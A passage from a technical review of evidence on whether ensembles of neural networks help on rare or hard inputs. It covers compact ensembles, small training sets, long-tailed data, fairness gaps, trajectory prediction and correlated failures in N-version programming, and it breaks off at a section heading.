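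The result is evidence against the idea that ensembles have a special advantage on unfamiliar images. It doesn't show whether an ensemble beats a single network with the same number of weights or the same computation, because Abe and colleagues matched the four ResNet-18s and the wider network only on accuracy. They call ensembling a reliable way to improve a network and acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always easy. If an ensemble reaches a given accuracy with fewer weights or less computation, their findings give no reason to avoid it.

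Their evidence on compact ensembles is thin. They state that the same line fits MIMO, Monte Carlo dropout and BatchEnsemble, but their appendix lists only 13 MIMO models, 5 models with Monte Carlo dropout and no BatchEnsembles. The shifted test sets show familiar classes under new conditions, and all the training sets had plenty of images of every class. The study therefore did not test how a network performs after training on only five examples of tree-hauling trucks.

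### Splitting one network into several

Other researchers have held the total number of weights fixed and compared accuracy. In *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020) tested WideResNet-28-10, a standard image network with 36.8 million weights, against 16 networks of the same depth but a quarter of the width. Each small network had about 2.3 million weights, so the total was the same. On CIFAR-100, the single network scored 80.60% and the 16 small ones together scored 82.52%, making about a tenth fewer errors.

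The advantage appeared at all but several of the smallest budgets, both with two designs of image network on the two CIFAR collections and with a language model that translated German into English. Chirkova and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that extra width adds almost nothing once a network is wide enough. Two half-size networks are then each nearly as good as the original, and averaging them improves on it. A network that is still too small for its task gains more from extra width. The best number of members and the best size for each member therefore both rose with the budget.

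This is awkward for compact ensembles, which are mainly meant to run on small devices. But the budget at which splitting began to help was much lower for WideResNet than for VGG, an older and less accurate design, so a carmaker could not safely assume that the result for one network holds for another. In most cases, splitting still helped at budgets several times smaller than the standard size.

Tuning affected the size of the advantage. Chirkova and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each network size. With VGG and WideResNet, this mostly helped the large networks, and the best ensembles had fewer, larger members than without tuning. A more careful search on WideResNet improved most of the single networks again, but the ensembles still did better. The searches tuned each member by itself, so settings chosen for the whole ensemble might have improved the ensembles further.

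*On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) found the same advantage for ensembles in the quality of the predicted probabilities, and reports that splitting a network into a fairly small number of members made training and testing only moderately slower. In *More or Less*, Wasay and Idreos compared ensembles with single image networks that had the same total number of weights. They found a wide range of designs in which the ensemble was more accurate, trained faster and ran at a comparable speed. Laurent and colleagues later found that Packed-Ensembles also beat a single ResNet-50 while using fewer weights and less arithmetic.

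These are again gains in average accuracy on balanced data, and they leave open whether splitting would pay on a class with five images.

### Small training sets

Brigato and Iocchi (2021) ran the equal-computation experiments most relevant to rare classes, in *On the Effectiveness of Neural Ensembles for Image Classification with Small Datasets*. They cut well-known image collections down to between 10 and 250 training images per class and left the test sets unchanged. For each collection, they compared a deep network, a shallower but wider one, and an ensemble of small networks, all with the same total number of arithmetic operations per prediction. Networks of one family with equal operations also have similar numbers of weights, so the comparison roughly matches both.

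The table shows the ensemble against the better of the two single designs. SVHN is a collection of house-number digits, and Stanford Dogs contains 120 breeds. The accuracies are averages over five runs:

| Collection and model | 10 images per class | 50 | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one wide network | 32.1% | 54.6% | 62.8% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 small networks | 34.9% | 58.1% | 67.0% | 76.9% |
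| CIFAR-100, one wide network | 19.7% | 45.2% | 54.9% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 small networks | 22.6% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 65.4% |
| SVHN, one deep network | 16.7% | 78.4% | 86.5% | 89.6% |
| SVHN, 6 small networks | 14.0% | 82.0% | 87.7% | 91.6% |
| Stanford Dogs, one wide network | 7.3% | 29.3% | 47.8% | – |
| Stanford Dogs, 3 small networks | 8.4% | 35.1% | 53.4% | – |

By the paper's count, the budgets were about 9.5 million operations for CIFAR, 0.5 million for SVHN and 14.3 million for the dogs dataset. The ensembles scored 1 to 6 points higher than the single networks in most cases. On CIFAR-100 with 250 images per class, the two tied. On SVHN with 10 images per class, every model did little better than guessing, and the differences were within the variation between runs. The largest gains came from VGG networks at 4.5 million operations. With 250 CIFAR-100 images per class, an ensemble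 of five small VGG networks scored 55.2% and a single wide one scored 45.5%.

The choice of single network mattered at least as much. With 50 images per class of CIFAR-10, the deep network scored 43.7%, so if the comparison had left out the wide network, the ensemble's gain would have appeared to be 14 points instead of 3.5. Most of the benefit came from the first few members. In tests with different numbers of small ResNets, the largest gain usually came from going from one network to five.

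Brigato and Iocchi suggest that ensembles do well on little data because they learn simpler functions. They measured how much each model's output changed when the pixels changed slightly. The deep networks' outputs generally changed most and the ensembles' least. This is plausible, since a large change in one member's output has little effect on an average of 20, but the measurement does not prove that lower sensitivity caused the higher accuracy.

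The ensemble's advantage can disappear with only a little extra data. One study compared five ResNet-10s with another team's published results for a single ResNet-50 on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. The ensemble led by 5.1 points with 5 images per species, 2.1 with 10 and 0.9 with 20, but trailed by 1.1 with 30.

Better training data can also improve accuracy more than extra ensemble members. An earlier method, GLICO, trains one large network on additional images from a generative model. On CIFAR-100, with 10 to 100 images per class, GLICO beat an ensemble of 20 networks by about 2 to 4 points. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble matched or beat GLICO. GLICO had the advantage of a pretrained network to evaluate its images, which the ensemble lacked, but a developer who wants better accuracy on rare inputs can use one too.

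A small dataset resembles a rare class only in that each class has few examples. In these experiments every class was equally scarce. CIFAR-10 with 10 images per class is a training set of 100 images, and a tiny network can fit all of them. In ImageNet-LT, the members would also have to learn the many images of common classes, and a small member may have little capacity left for the rare ones. Brigato and Iocchi say that members must be large enough to fit the training data and that fewer, larger networks may win on harder tasks. Equal scarcity also removes the bias towards common labels, a bias that averaging does not correct. Their results make it plausible that a compact ensemble would help on rare classes, but a long-tailed experiment could easily give a different result.

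### Digits on misleading backgrounds

A small experiment from January 2026 produced a large gain for ensembles in one condition and a large loss in another. It is reported in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Hidayat placed black silhouettes of handwritten digits on photographs from CIFAR-10. In training, each digit had its own set of backgrounds, so a network could identify the digit from the background alone. In the main test, the same backgrounds appeared behind the wrong digits. Memorising the backgrounds is easy when each digit has only a few, but becomes harder than learning the digits when each has many.

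With eight backgrounds per digit, one small network of 62,000 weights scored 71.3% on the misleading images, and eight of them together scored 88.4%. The share of answers that matched the background instead of the digit fell from 26.9% to 16.3%. With four backgrounds, using eight networks raised the score only from 37.5% to 42.1%. With 32 or more, a single network exceeded 91%, so there was little left to gain. The choice of ensemble members also affected accuracy most at intermediate levels of difficulty. These results fit the explanation that averaging helps when some training runs rely on the shortcut and others don't.

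The gain of 17.1 points has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 8.4 to 26.8, and it does not come from a comparison at equal size, because eight networks have eight times the weights of one. The gain also depended on Hidayat's unusual choice to train these networks to minimise squared error. With the usual cross-entropy loss, eight networks scored about 37% at the same difficulty and one scored about 38%.

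The thesis compares an ensemble with a single network of similar total size only once, using a different design and 16 backgrounds per digit. Two networks with 349,000 weights in total scored 25.4 points lower than one deeper network with 369,000. The confidence interval runs from 7.4 to 42.5 points, so the single network was probably better, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. Hidayat excluded runs that failed to learn the training task, which removed 6 of the 20 results for the smaller design and 1 of the 10 for the larger. A pair is the smallest possible ensemble, and the second network added only 2.5 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

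Networks with more weights did not reliably avoid the shortcut, either. With eight backgrounds, the network of 62,000 weights was far more accurate than single copies of both larger designs, which scored 13.0% and 26.6%. The better choice in this experiment depended on which features each design tended to learn, and the number of weights would not have predicted it.

### Whether ensembles win at larger scale

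If single networks saturate as they grow, ensembles should become more competitive at larger sizes. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tried to predict where ensembles would overtake single networks. Across several families of language models, they measured the average loss of a single model and the *spread*, the amount by which averaging the models' outputs lowers the loss. The average loss falls as models grow. The spread also falls, because larger models agree more, but more slowly.

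For *S* models with *N* parameters each, compared with one model *S* times as large trained on the same data, the ensemble wins when

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right) c\,N^{-\gamma} > a\,N^{-\alpha}\left(1 - S^{-\alpha}\right)$$

The left side is the loss that averaging removes, and the right side is the loss that the extra size removes. The constants *a* and *c* set the scale of each, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set how fast each shrinks as models grow. Since $\alpha$ was larger than $\gamma$ in every family they fitted, the right side shrinks faster, and the ensemble must have the lower loss beyond some size if the pattern continues.

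That size may be enormous. If $\alpha$ = 0.25 and $\gamma$ = 0.15, close to the fitted values for one family, the advantage of doubling the model over adding a second one falls as $N^{-0.1}$. If doubling helps twice as much at one billion parameters per member, each member would need 1,024 times as many parameters, about a trillion, for the two options to help equally. If $\gamma$ were 0.20, each member would need about a million times as many, so a small error in either exponent greatly changes the estimated crossover size.

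The prediction also assumes that both trends continue beyond the sizes measured, that loss falls equally fast with model size and with training data, and that the amount of data hardly affects the spread. The estimate of $\alpha$ depends on the lowest loss that any model could reach, which nobody knows exactly. In the measurements, the gap between ensembles and larger models generally narrowed with size, but most ensembles still had the higher loss. The exceptions included specialised text unlike much of the training data, such as chess games, music notation and chemical formulas, where members disagreed much more and some ensembles reached a lower loss than the larger model. This is the most encouraging result for rare inputs, but it comes from text prediction, and nobody has shown that perception networks follow the same laws.

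When data is scarce, ensembles may start to outperform single networks at a lower budget. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cite *Pre-training under infinite compute*, in which Kim and colleagues (2026) found that ensembles can beat larger language models when training reuses the same data many times. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a simplified mathematical model with a fixed set of data. Widening one model worked better at low budgets, but at higher budgets ensembles achieved a lower loss than any single model tested. That result depended on how wide the single models were allowed to be. A carmaker with a few dozen real clips of tree-hauling trucks also has to reuse them many times in training.

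A further result from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues counts against the cheapest ways of building an ensemble. They let members share the early part of training and then separate. The fraction of the spread that this destroyed was approximately

$$0.857 \left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

where *b/T* is the share of training that the members had in common. Members that separate halfway lose about 63% of the spread, and members that separate with a tenth of the training left lose about 82%. Training only small add-on sets of weights reduced it by a further factor of two to four. If vision networks behave similarly, members that all start from one pretrained model would gain much less from averaging than independently trained members do. Rewarding the members for disagreeing did not solve the problem. It raised the spread but made each member worse by nearly as much, like the rewards that Zhu and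 colleagues tested on image experts.

### When to split a network

Splitting a network into an ensemble is most promising when the budget is large enough for the task that one network has stopped improving with width, and when independent training runs make different mistakes. Very small training sets also favour splitting, provided the members can fit the data. One network is the better choice when the budget is too small for the members to learn the task, or when every member would pick up the same shortcut. In a long-tailed perception task on a car's computer, the rare classes have few examples, which favours splitting, but the common classes are numerous and varied and need capacity, which favours one network.

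RIDE comes closest to a direct test. Its two experts beat one network on rare classes with slightly less computation. But the experts share layers and their training rewards disagreement, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from splitting a network and averaging the parts.

To isolate the effect of ensembling, researchers could repeat Chirkova and colleagues' procedure on long-tailed data. They would fix the total number of weights and the computation per image, then compare one network with ensembles of 2, 4, 8 and 16 independent networks. Every arrangement would use the same loss and images, and its training settings would be tuned equally thoroughly. The single network should be tested in both a deep and a wide version, because Brigato and Iocchi's results show how much a poor choice can exaggerate the ensemble's advantage. Repeating the test at several total sizes would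 show whether ensembles start to beat single networks below or above the size a car's computer can run. Repeating it with pretrained networks would show whether members that share most of their training still differ enough to be worth combining.

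## Do the gains from ensembling go to rare inputs?

A small improvement on common inputs can raise an ensemble's average accuracy above that of a single network using the same computing resources, even if the ensemble does no better on rare inputs. Most comparisons that match resources report only the average. Evidence about which inputs benefit comes mainly from other studies, whose ensembles usually use several times the resources of one network.

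### Gains on the worst classes

Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023) report in *FAIR-Ensemble* that the gains from ensembling go mostly to the classes on which a single network is least accurate. They trained 20 networks with the same design, settings and training images, varying only the starting weights, the order of the images and the random alterations made to them. They repeated this with several designs on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, and compared the ten classes with the lowest accuracy with the ten with the highest.

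With every design, accuracy rose more on the worst classes (5 to 13 percentage points) than on the best (1 to 4). Average accuracy levelled off after four or five networks, but accuracy on the worst classes was still rising at 20. Compact ensembles usually have only a few members, so they are likely to miss some of this gain. The 20-network ensemble also used 20 times the computation of the single network it was compared with, and Abe and colleagues found that a larger single network can reproduce an ensemble's gains.

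The ensemble members disagreed far more about the worst classes than about the best. On CIFAR-100, two ResNet-18s gave different answers for 39.9% of images in the worst classes and 7.8% in the best. On TinyImageNet, an ensemble of 20 ResNet-50s raised accuracy on the worst classes from 22.0% to 28.1%, which leaves 72% of those images wrong. Ko and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they conclude that failures on the worst classes are not systematic and that ensembling can overcome them.

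CIFAR-100 is balanced, so these classes are also hard rather than rare. For all six designs tested on it, "boy" was among the ten worst classes and "motorcycle" among the ten best, which matches the recall Pukowski and Osmani found for those two classes.

### Points gained and errors removed

Ko and colleagues measure the gain by dividing the ensemble's accuracy by a single network's. This ratio favours classes on which the single network has low accuracy. Accuracy can double on a class that starts at 20%, but can rise by at most a ninth on one that starts at 90%.

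Another way to compare the classes is by the share of errors that ensembling removes. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the error rate fell from 49.30% to 41.66% on the worst classes and from 7.60% to 6.47% on the best. That is about 15% fewer errors in both. The table gives the same calculation for every design, worked out here from the accuracies that Ko and colleagues list:

| Errors removed by 20 networks | CIFAR-100, worst classes | CIFAR-100, best classes | TinyImageNet, worst classes | TinyImageNet, best classes |
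|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | 15% | 15% | 10% | 22% |
| ResNet-18 | 19% | 27% | 10% | 15% |
| ResNet-34 | 17% | 22% | 8% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 15% | 8% | 9% |
| VGG16 | 23% | 16% | 17% | 10% |
| MLP-Mixer (CIFAR-100) or ViT (TinyImageNet) | 12% | 22% | 6% | 9% |

Only VGG16 clearly favours the worst classes. In eight of the twelve comparisons, the best classes lost a larger share of their errors.

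Ensembling gives 7.6 more correct answers per 100 hard images, which is a real benefit. But a method that removed the same share of errors from all inputs, easy or hard, would also gain the most percentage points where errors were most common. The larger point gain on hard inputs is therefore weak evidence that ensembling has any special advantage on them.

The way Ko and colleagues chose the classes may also have exaggerated the gain. They ranked the classes by a base network's accuracy, and they seem to have used the same network as the single-network baseline. If they ranked and scored the classes on the same test images, some classes were in the bottom ten partly because that network happened to score low on them. Almost any other network would do better on those classes. Suppose that 20 classes all have a true accuracy of 50%, and that chance variation in training typically moves each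 score by 4 points. The ten lowest scores would average about 47%, so an ensemble with no real advantage would appear to gain 3 points.

According to the paper's appendix, the lists of classes instead come from the averaged test accuracies of the 20-model ensembles. That would reduce the bias, because an average over 20 networks depends less on the luck of one run. Ranking the classes on one set of images and scoring them on another would have removed the bias.

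### Blond men in CelebA

One of Ko and colleagues' experiments did involve a rare group. They used an ensemble of twenty ResNet-18s to classify hair in the CelebA portraits as blond or dark. In this collection, 15% of the people are blond and 6% of those are men, so blond men make up about 0.9% of the total. Ensembling raised accuracy from 92.02% to 94.04% overall and from 9.44% to 21.80% on blond men.

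The ensemble still misclassified 78% of the blond men, despite a large gain of 12 points. It removed 14% of the errors on them, compared with 25% on the whole task.

The single network's 9.44% accuracy may also be unusually low. When networks vote between two labels, at least half must be right for the ensemble to be right, so the ensemble's accuracy can be at most twice its members' average. Twice 9.44% is 18.88%, less than the ensemble's reported 21.80%. Averaging probabilities instead of voting can exceed this limit if the networks that are right are also the most confident, but it seems more likely that the single network did worse on blond men than most of the others. CelebA's standard test set has only 180 blond men, so 9.44% is 17 correct answers, and a few more would noticeably change the comparison.

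Changing the training objective seems to help much more. On the same collection, Sagawa and colleagues' group robust training raised a single network's worst-group accuracy from 37.8% to 86.7%. The two experiments used different settings, but the difference between their gains is large.

### Ensembles that widened a gap

Ensembling can also help a group that was already better off. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, trained 1,000 networks, ten for each combination of five designs, four tasks and five repetitions. Three tasks were to judge age, gender or race from photographs of faces, and the fourth was to decide whether a chest X-ray showed no abnormality. For each task they divided the people into two groups, such as men and women, and compared an ensemble of ten networks with its average member.

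They used three measures of unfairness, all of which are zero when the groups are treated alike. The *statistical parity difference* is the difference between the groups in how often the network gives the positive label. It says little about accuracy, because the groups may really contain different shares of positive cases. The *equal opportunity difference* is the difference in recall. The *average odds difference* also counts false positives:

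$$\text{AOD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left|\text{TPR}_1 - \text{TPR}_0\right| + \tfrac{1}{2}\left|\text{FPR}_1 - \text{FPR}_0\right|$$

where TPR is recall, FPR is the share of true negatives that the network wrongly labels positive, and the subscripts stand for the advantaged group (1) and the disadvantaged group (0). If recall is 90% in one group and 80% in the other, and the false positive rates are 5% and 9%, the equal opportunity difference is 10 points and the average odds difference is 7.

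Ensembling had one of its clearest effects on ResNet-50s that classified people by age. Accuracy rose from 79.4% to 81.6%, but the recall gap between men and women widened from 15.3 to 17.1 points because recall rose for men and stayed the same for women. False positives, however, fell more for women. On the X-rays, the recall gap between age groups grew from 17.4 to 18.2 points. Other gaps narrowed slightly. For example, when the networks classified people by gender, the recall gap between younger and older people fell from 11.4 to 10.7 points.

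Accuracy rose for both groups in every task, so a developer who wants the best result for the worse-off group would still choose the ensemble. One who has to keep error rates similar between the groups might hesitate. Like the worst classes in CIFAR-100, most of these groups were not rare. In the face data, Schweighofer and colleagues set the cutoff between young and old at age 40 to make the two groups roughly equal in size.

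### Why one group gains more

Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to differences in how much the members' predictions vary. For one image, they measure this as

$$\text{DIV} = \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_n$$

where $p_n$ is the probability that member *n* gives to the correct label. If two members both give it 0.6, the result is zero and averaging changes nothing. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.3, the average is still 0.6, but the result is 0.14. In the examples they present, this measure differed substantially between groups when ensembling changed the gap, and hardly at all when it did not.

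The researchers tested the explanation by creating two artificial groups of inputs. The networks had to tell T-shirts from shirts, and every input contained two pictures. In one group the two pictures were identical. In the other they showed different garments of the same type, so a network could learn to rely on either picture or both, and the networks' predictions varied more. Ensembling raised overall accuracy from 89.4% to 92.4%, but the group with identical pictures did not gain significantly. The recall gap grew from 8.0 to 13.3 points. The effect shrank as they replaced more of the extra picture with noise.

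The gains went to the group whose inputs contained more useful information, which the ensemble members had used in different ways. A rare class with five training images may give the members much less to combine.

*Hardt post-processing*, a simple correction, can narrow these gaps. It sets a separate probability threshold for each group, whereas a network normally gives the positive label above 0.5. Lowering the threshold for the group with lower recall finds more of its positive cases but also produces more false positives. The method suits ensembles because their probabilities match actual frequencies more closely than a single network's do. For a single network, any threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 gave similar accuracy, so none was clearly best. In the gender task, separate thresholds cut the ensemble's recall gap between age groups from 10.7 to 5.4 points and left accuracy at 91.3%.

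However, using a special threshold for each group requires knowing which group each new image belongs to. A hospital usually knows a patient's age, so it can choose the threshold for that age group. A self-driving car would have to recognise a truck carrying trees before it could choose the threshold for such trucks, and the threshold would then be unnecessary.

### Averaging probabilities or scores

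The method of combining the members can matter too. Most ensembles average probabilities, but some average the logits, the scores before softmax. The combined probability of class *k* is then proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} s_{m,k}\right)$$

where $s_{m,k}$ is member *m*'s score for the class. This gives very confident members more influence. Suppose that one of three members gives "truck" a probability of 0.999 and "tree" 0.001, while the other two give "truck" 0.2 and "tree" 0.8. Averaging probabilities gives "truck" 0.47, so the answer is "tree". Averaging logits gives "truck" 0.80. That helps if the confident member has learned from a rare training image, and hurts if it is confidently wrong.

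*The Effects of Ensembling on Long-Tailed Data* (Buchanan, Pleiss and Cunningham, 2023) found no significant difference in accuracy between averaging the members' logits and averaging their probabilities when the data was balanced. On long-tailed data, averaging logits had an advantage when the members had trained with a loss that reduces the bias towards common classes. Part of the reason may be that corrections such as logit adjustment add a fixed amount to each class's logit, and whether this happens before or after averaging matters only if the system averages probabilities.

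Differences in confidence between members may also affect which averaging method works best. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combined audio and video models to recognise emotions in recorded clips. Averaging logits was the most accurate method at every ensemble size from two to eight, and averaging probabilities was the least accurate. Adjusting the confidence of each type of model before averaging removed some of the difference. The members of a compact ensemble usually have the same design and input, so their confidence is probably better matched and the choice of method may matter less.

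### Large errors in trajectory prediction

A driving system also has to predict where other vehicles will go. Thuremella, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction*, combined three existing models without retraining them. AutoBot has 1.5 million weights, Wayformer 16.5 million and MTR 60.1 million. For each vehicle, the ensemble averages the most likely path from each model, giving more weight to the more confident ones. The table shows the average distance in metres between the predicted and actual final positions on two collections of recorded traffic:

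| | MTR alone | AutoBot and Wayformer | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuScenes, all cases | 6.59 | 6.57 | 5.91 |
| NuScenes, worst 1% | 35.30 | 33.12 | 30.30 |
| Argoverse 2, all cases | 4.75 | 5.94 | 4.69 |
| Argoverse 2, worst 1% | 34.66 | 34.78 | 30.86 |

Compared with MTR, the three models together cut the error in the worst 1% of cases by 14% on NuScenes and 11% on Argoverse 2. They cut the overall error by 10% on NuScenes and 1% on Argoverse 2, so the gains were proportionally larger in the tail on both datasets.

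But this tail consists of the cases each model predicts worst, which need not be rare and differ between models. Averaging can shrink the tail simply by spreading large errors over more cases. Suppose two models are each 20 metres off in one case out of ten and perfect in the rest, and they fail in different cases. If we average their predicted paths, the ensemble is 10 metres off in two cases. The error in the worst tenth falls from 20 metres to 10, while the average error stays at 2 metres. This helps if one very large error is more dangerous than two moderate ones, but it does not show that the ensemble predicts rare events better.

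The three models together need 1.6 times as much computation as MTR, and the study did not compare them with a single network that needs the same amount. The closest check is the pair of smaller models, which needs about 60% of MTR's computation. On NuScenes, which has 32,000 vehicle paths, the pair matched MTR overall and did better in the worst 1% of cases. On Argoverse 2, which has almost 180,000, the pair was much worse than MTR overall. This fits the evidence that ensembles do best relative to single networks when training data is scarce, although the three models also differ in design.

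Averaging paths can also create a new kind of error. If one model predicts that a vehicle will go straight and another predicts that it will turn right, the average is a path between the two that no driver would take. The ensemble gives a low confidence score when its members disagree, so the car's planning software would have some warning.

### Disagreement per error

These results are easier to reconcile with a ratio that Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, use to explain when ensembling pays. They relate the share of errors removed to the *disagreement-error ratio*, which is how often two members disagree divided by how often one member is wrong. Ko and colleagues' figures for the ResNet-18 allow a rough check:

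| | Disagreement | Error of one network | Ratio | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, worst classes | 39.9% | 50.3% | 0.79 | 19% |
| CIFAR-100, best classes | 7.8% | 8.0% | 0.97 | 27% |
| TinyImageNet, worst classes | 33.2% | 83.4% | 0.40 | 10% |
| TinyImageNet, best classes | 9.2% | 15.8% | 0.58 | 15% |

On CIFAR-100, the networks disagreed about five times as often on the worst classes as on the best, but they were wrong more than six times as often, so the worst classes gained more points but lost a smaller share of their errors. Schweighofer and colleagues' groups started much closer together, with a recall gap of 15 points in the age task, compared with about 42 points of accuracy between the best and worst CIFAR-100 classes. When groups have closer error rates, a difference in disagreement could more easily give the better-off group the larger gain.

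Disagreement between networks helps only if enough of them give the right answer. Wang and colleagues' 20 networks disagreed a great deal about few-shot classes, but after ordinary training, voting helped only on more common classes. This result is more direct evidence about rare classes than anything from the balanced collections.

Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025) show in *OxEnsemble* that, for tasks with two labels, a majority vote among members with independent errors will not lower a group's recall if every member finds more than half of that group's positive cases. If the members find fewer than half, this guarantee fails, and the vote lowers recall when the members' recall is equal. Real errors are not independent, so the 50% threshold is only a guide.

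Their method therefore raises each classifier's recall before the classifiers vote. It is a compact ensemble of 21 small classifiers that share one pretrained network, so it takes 5.8 milliseconds per image on a graphics chip, compared with 5.4 for a single classifier. Each member trains on a different part of the data, and the researchers use the rest to adjust its decisions until it reaches a required recall in every patient group.

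Rystrøm and colleagues tested this on medical images in which the smallest group had as few as 60 positive cases. They scored each method by the best accuracy it could reach while meeting a minimum recall in every group, averaged over minimums from 50% to 100%. On a collection of skin photographs, a single network scored 51.3%, an ensemble without the recall requirement scored 57.0%, and the full method, which adds that requirement, scored 67.7%. On a skin-cancer collection, the scores were 65.7%, just under 70% and 71.1%. Ensembling alone brought a moderate gain with almost no extra computation per image, and on the skin photographs the recall requirement added a further gain about twice as large. Because the score combines overall accuracy with recall in the worst group, it does not show how much of the gain from ensembling alone went to patients in the rare groups.

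*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reports worst-group and average accuracy separately for another ensemble built on the features of one network. On MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by context, the method added 3.6 points to a worst-group accuracy of 80.0% and 0.6 points to an average accuracy of 93.2%. Errors fell by 18% in the worst group and 9% overall, so the worst group gained more in both percentage points and relative error reduction. Some of that gain may not come from ensembling, because the method also trains new classifiers on the network's features, and Kirichenko and colleagues showed that retraining a single final layer can raise worst-group accuracy without an ensemble.

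## Do separate networks fail on the same rare inputs?

An ensemble can correct one member's mistake only if enough of the other members get the same input right. Suppose that five networks vote between "truck" and "tree", and that each is wrong on 30% of rare inputs. The vote is wrong when at least three networks are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is

$$10(0.3)^3(0.7)^2 + 5(0.3)^4(0.7) + (0.3)^5 = 0.163$$

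or 16.3%. With 25 such networks it would be under 2%.

Now suppose that every network gets the same 20% of inputs wrong, perhaps because branches cover the whole truck. Each network is still wrong on 30% overall, so it must be wrong on 12.5% of the remaining inputs. If those errors are independent, the vote is wrong on 1.6% of the remaining inputs, which adds 1.3 points to the 20%. The vote's total error rate is then 21.3%, and adding networks cannot bring it below 20%. Each network is as accurate as before, so a developer who tested them one at a time would not notice the difference.

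### What averaging leaves behind

Averages of numbers, such as estimates of the distance to an obstacle, have a similar limit. Let *M* members have the same bias and the same variance $\sigma^2$, and let *r* be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their average is the sum of *M* variances and *M*(*M* − 1) covariances, each equal to $r\sigma^2$, divided by $M^2$. The expected squared error is therefore

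$$\text{error}_M = \text{bias}^2 + \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{M}\right) + \text{noise}$$

where noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict. Adding members shrinks only the term (1 − *r*)/*M*. It leaves the shared bias and the correlated part of the variance, $r\sigma^2$, unchanged. The table shows how much of one network's variance remains:

| Correlation | 5 members | 20 members | Unlimited members |
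|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 53% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 91% | 90% |

At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of members does no better than two independent ones.

The simpler formula used earlier to compare an ensemble with one large network had no *r* because it held the training data fixed, counting any misleading effect of that data as bias. If we instead imagine collecting the data afresh many times, this effect becomes variance that all the members share, and *r* is the shared fraction of the total variance. That fraction may be large for a rare class. For example, if the only five training images of tree-hauling trucks all happen to show them in sunlight, every member learns from those same five images, whatever its random start.

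### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem before neural networks were common. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority's answer. The expected benefit depends on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

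Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs. More than one student had made the same mistake when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. They tested for an angle of zero but forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

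Failures can coincide even when programmers, or training runs, have no influence on each other. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. Two independent programs both fail on a random input with probability

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \bar\theta^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the average of $\theta$ over all inputs. If programs fail on 60% of the harder half of the inputs and on none of the easier half, each fails on 30% overall. Two fail together on 18%, twice the 9% that we would get by multiplying 30% by 30%. Separate networks would be truly independent only if every input were equally hard.

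AI systems that write code have the same problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 48 programs written with different combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 if the programs had failed independently. Many of the joint failures involved difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

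Voting still helped on average. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group. If the programs had failed independently, it would have fallen to less than one. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452, nearly a third, must have averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than the average for a single program. Voting gave these groups no benefit on average, presumably because two of the three programs shared a fault.

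### Shared errors in image networks

Ko and colleagues' figures on how often image networks disagree give a rough minimum for how many errors the networks have in common. If two networks are each wrong on a fraction *e* of images and disagree on a fraction *D*, both are wrong on at least *e* − *D*/2. On the ten best CIFAR-100 classes, two ResNet-18s were each wrong on 8.0% of images and disagreed on 7.8%, so both were wrong on at least 4.1%, compared with 0.6% if their errors had been independent. On the ten worst classes, both were wrong on at least 30% of images, compared with 25% for independent errors. In both cases, the second network was also wrong on at least half of the images the first got wrong.

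Those classes were hard rather than rare. Wang and colleagues trained 20 networks in the ordinary way, each on a different random sample, and on rare classes the networks shared a bias towards common labels.

Models with different designs and from different companies can also make the same mistakes. The five vision-language models that Vo and colleagues tested mostly gave the familiar answer for altered pictures, so an ensemble of them would usually have been wrong. Of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, 15 failed on the same version of one question. These tests exaggerate how often models fail together in ordinary use, because the researchers looked for questions that models get wrong.

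### How much disagreement a vote needs

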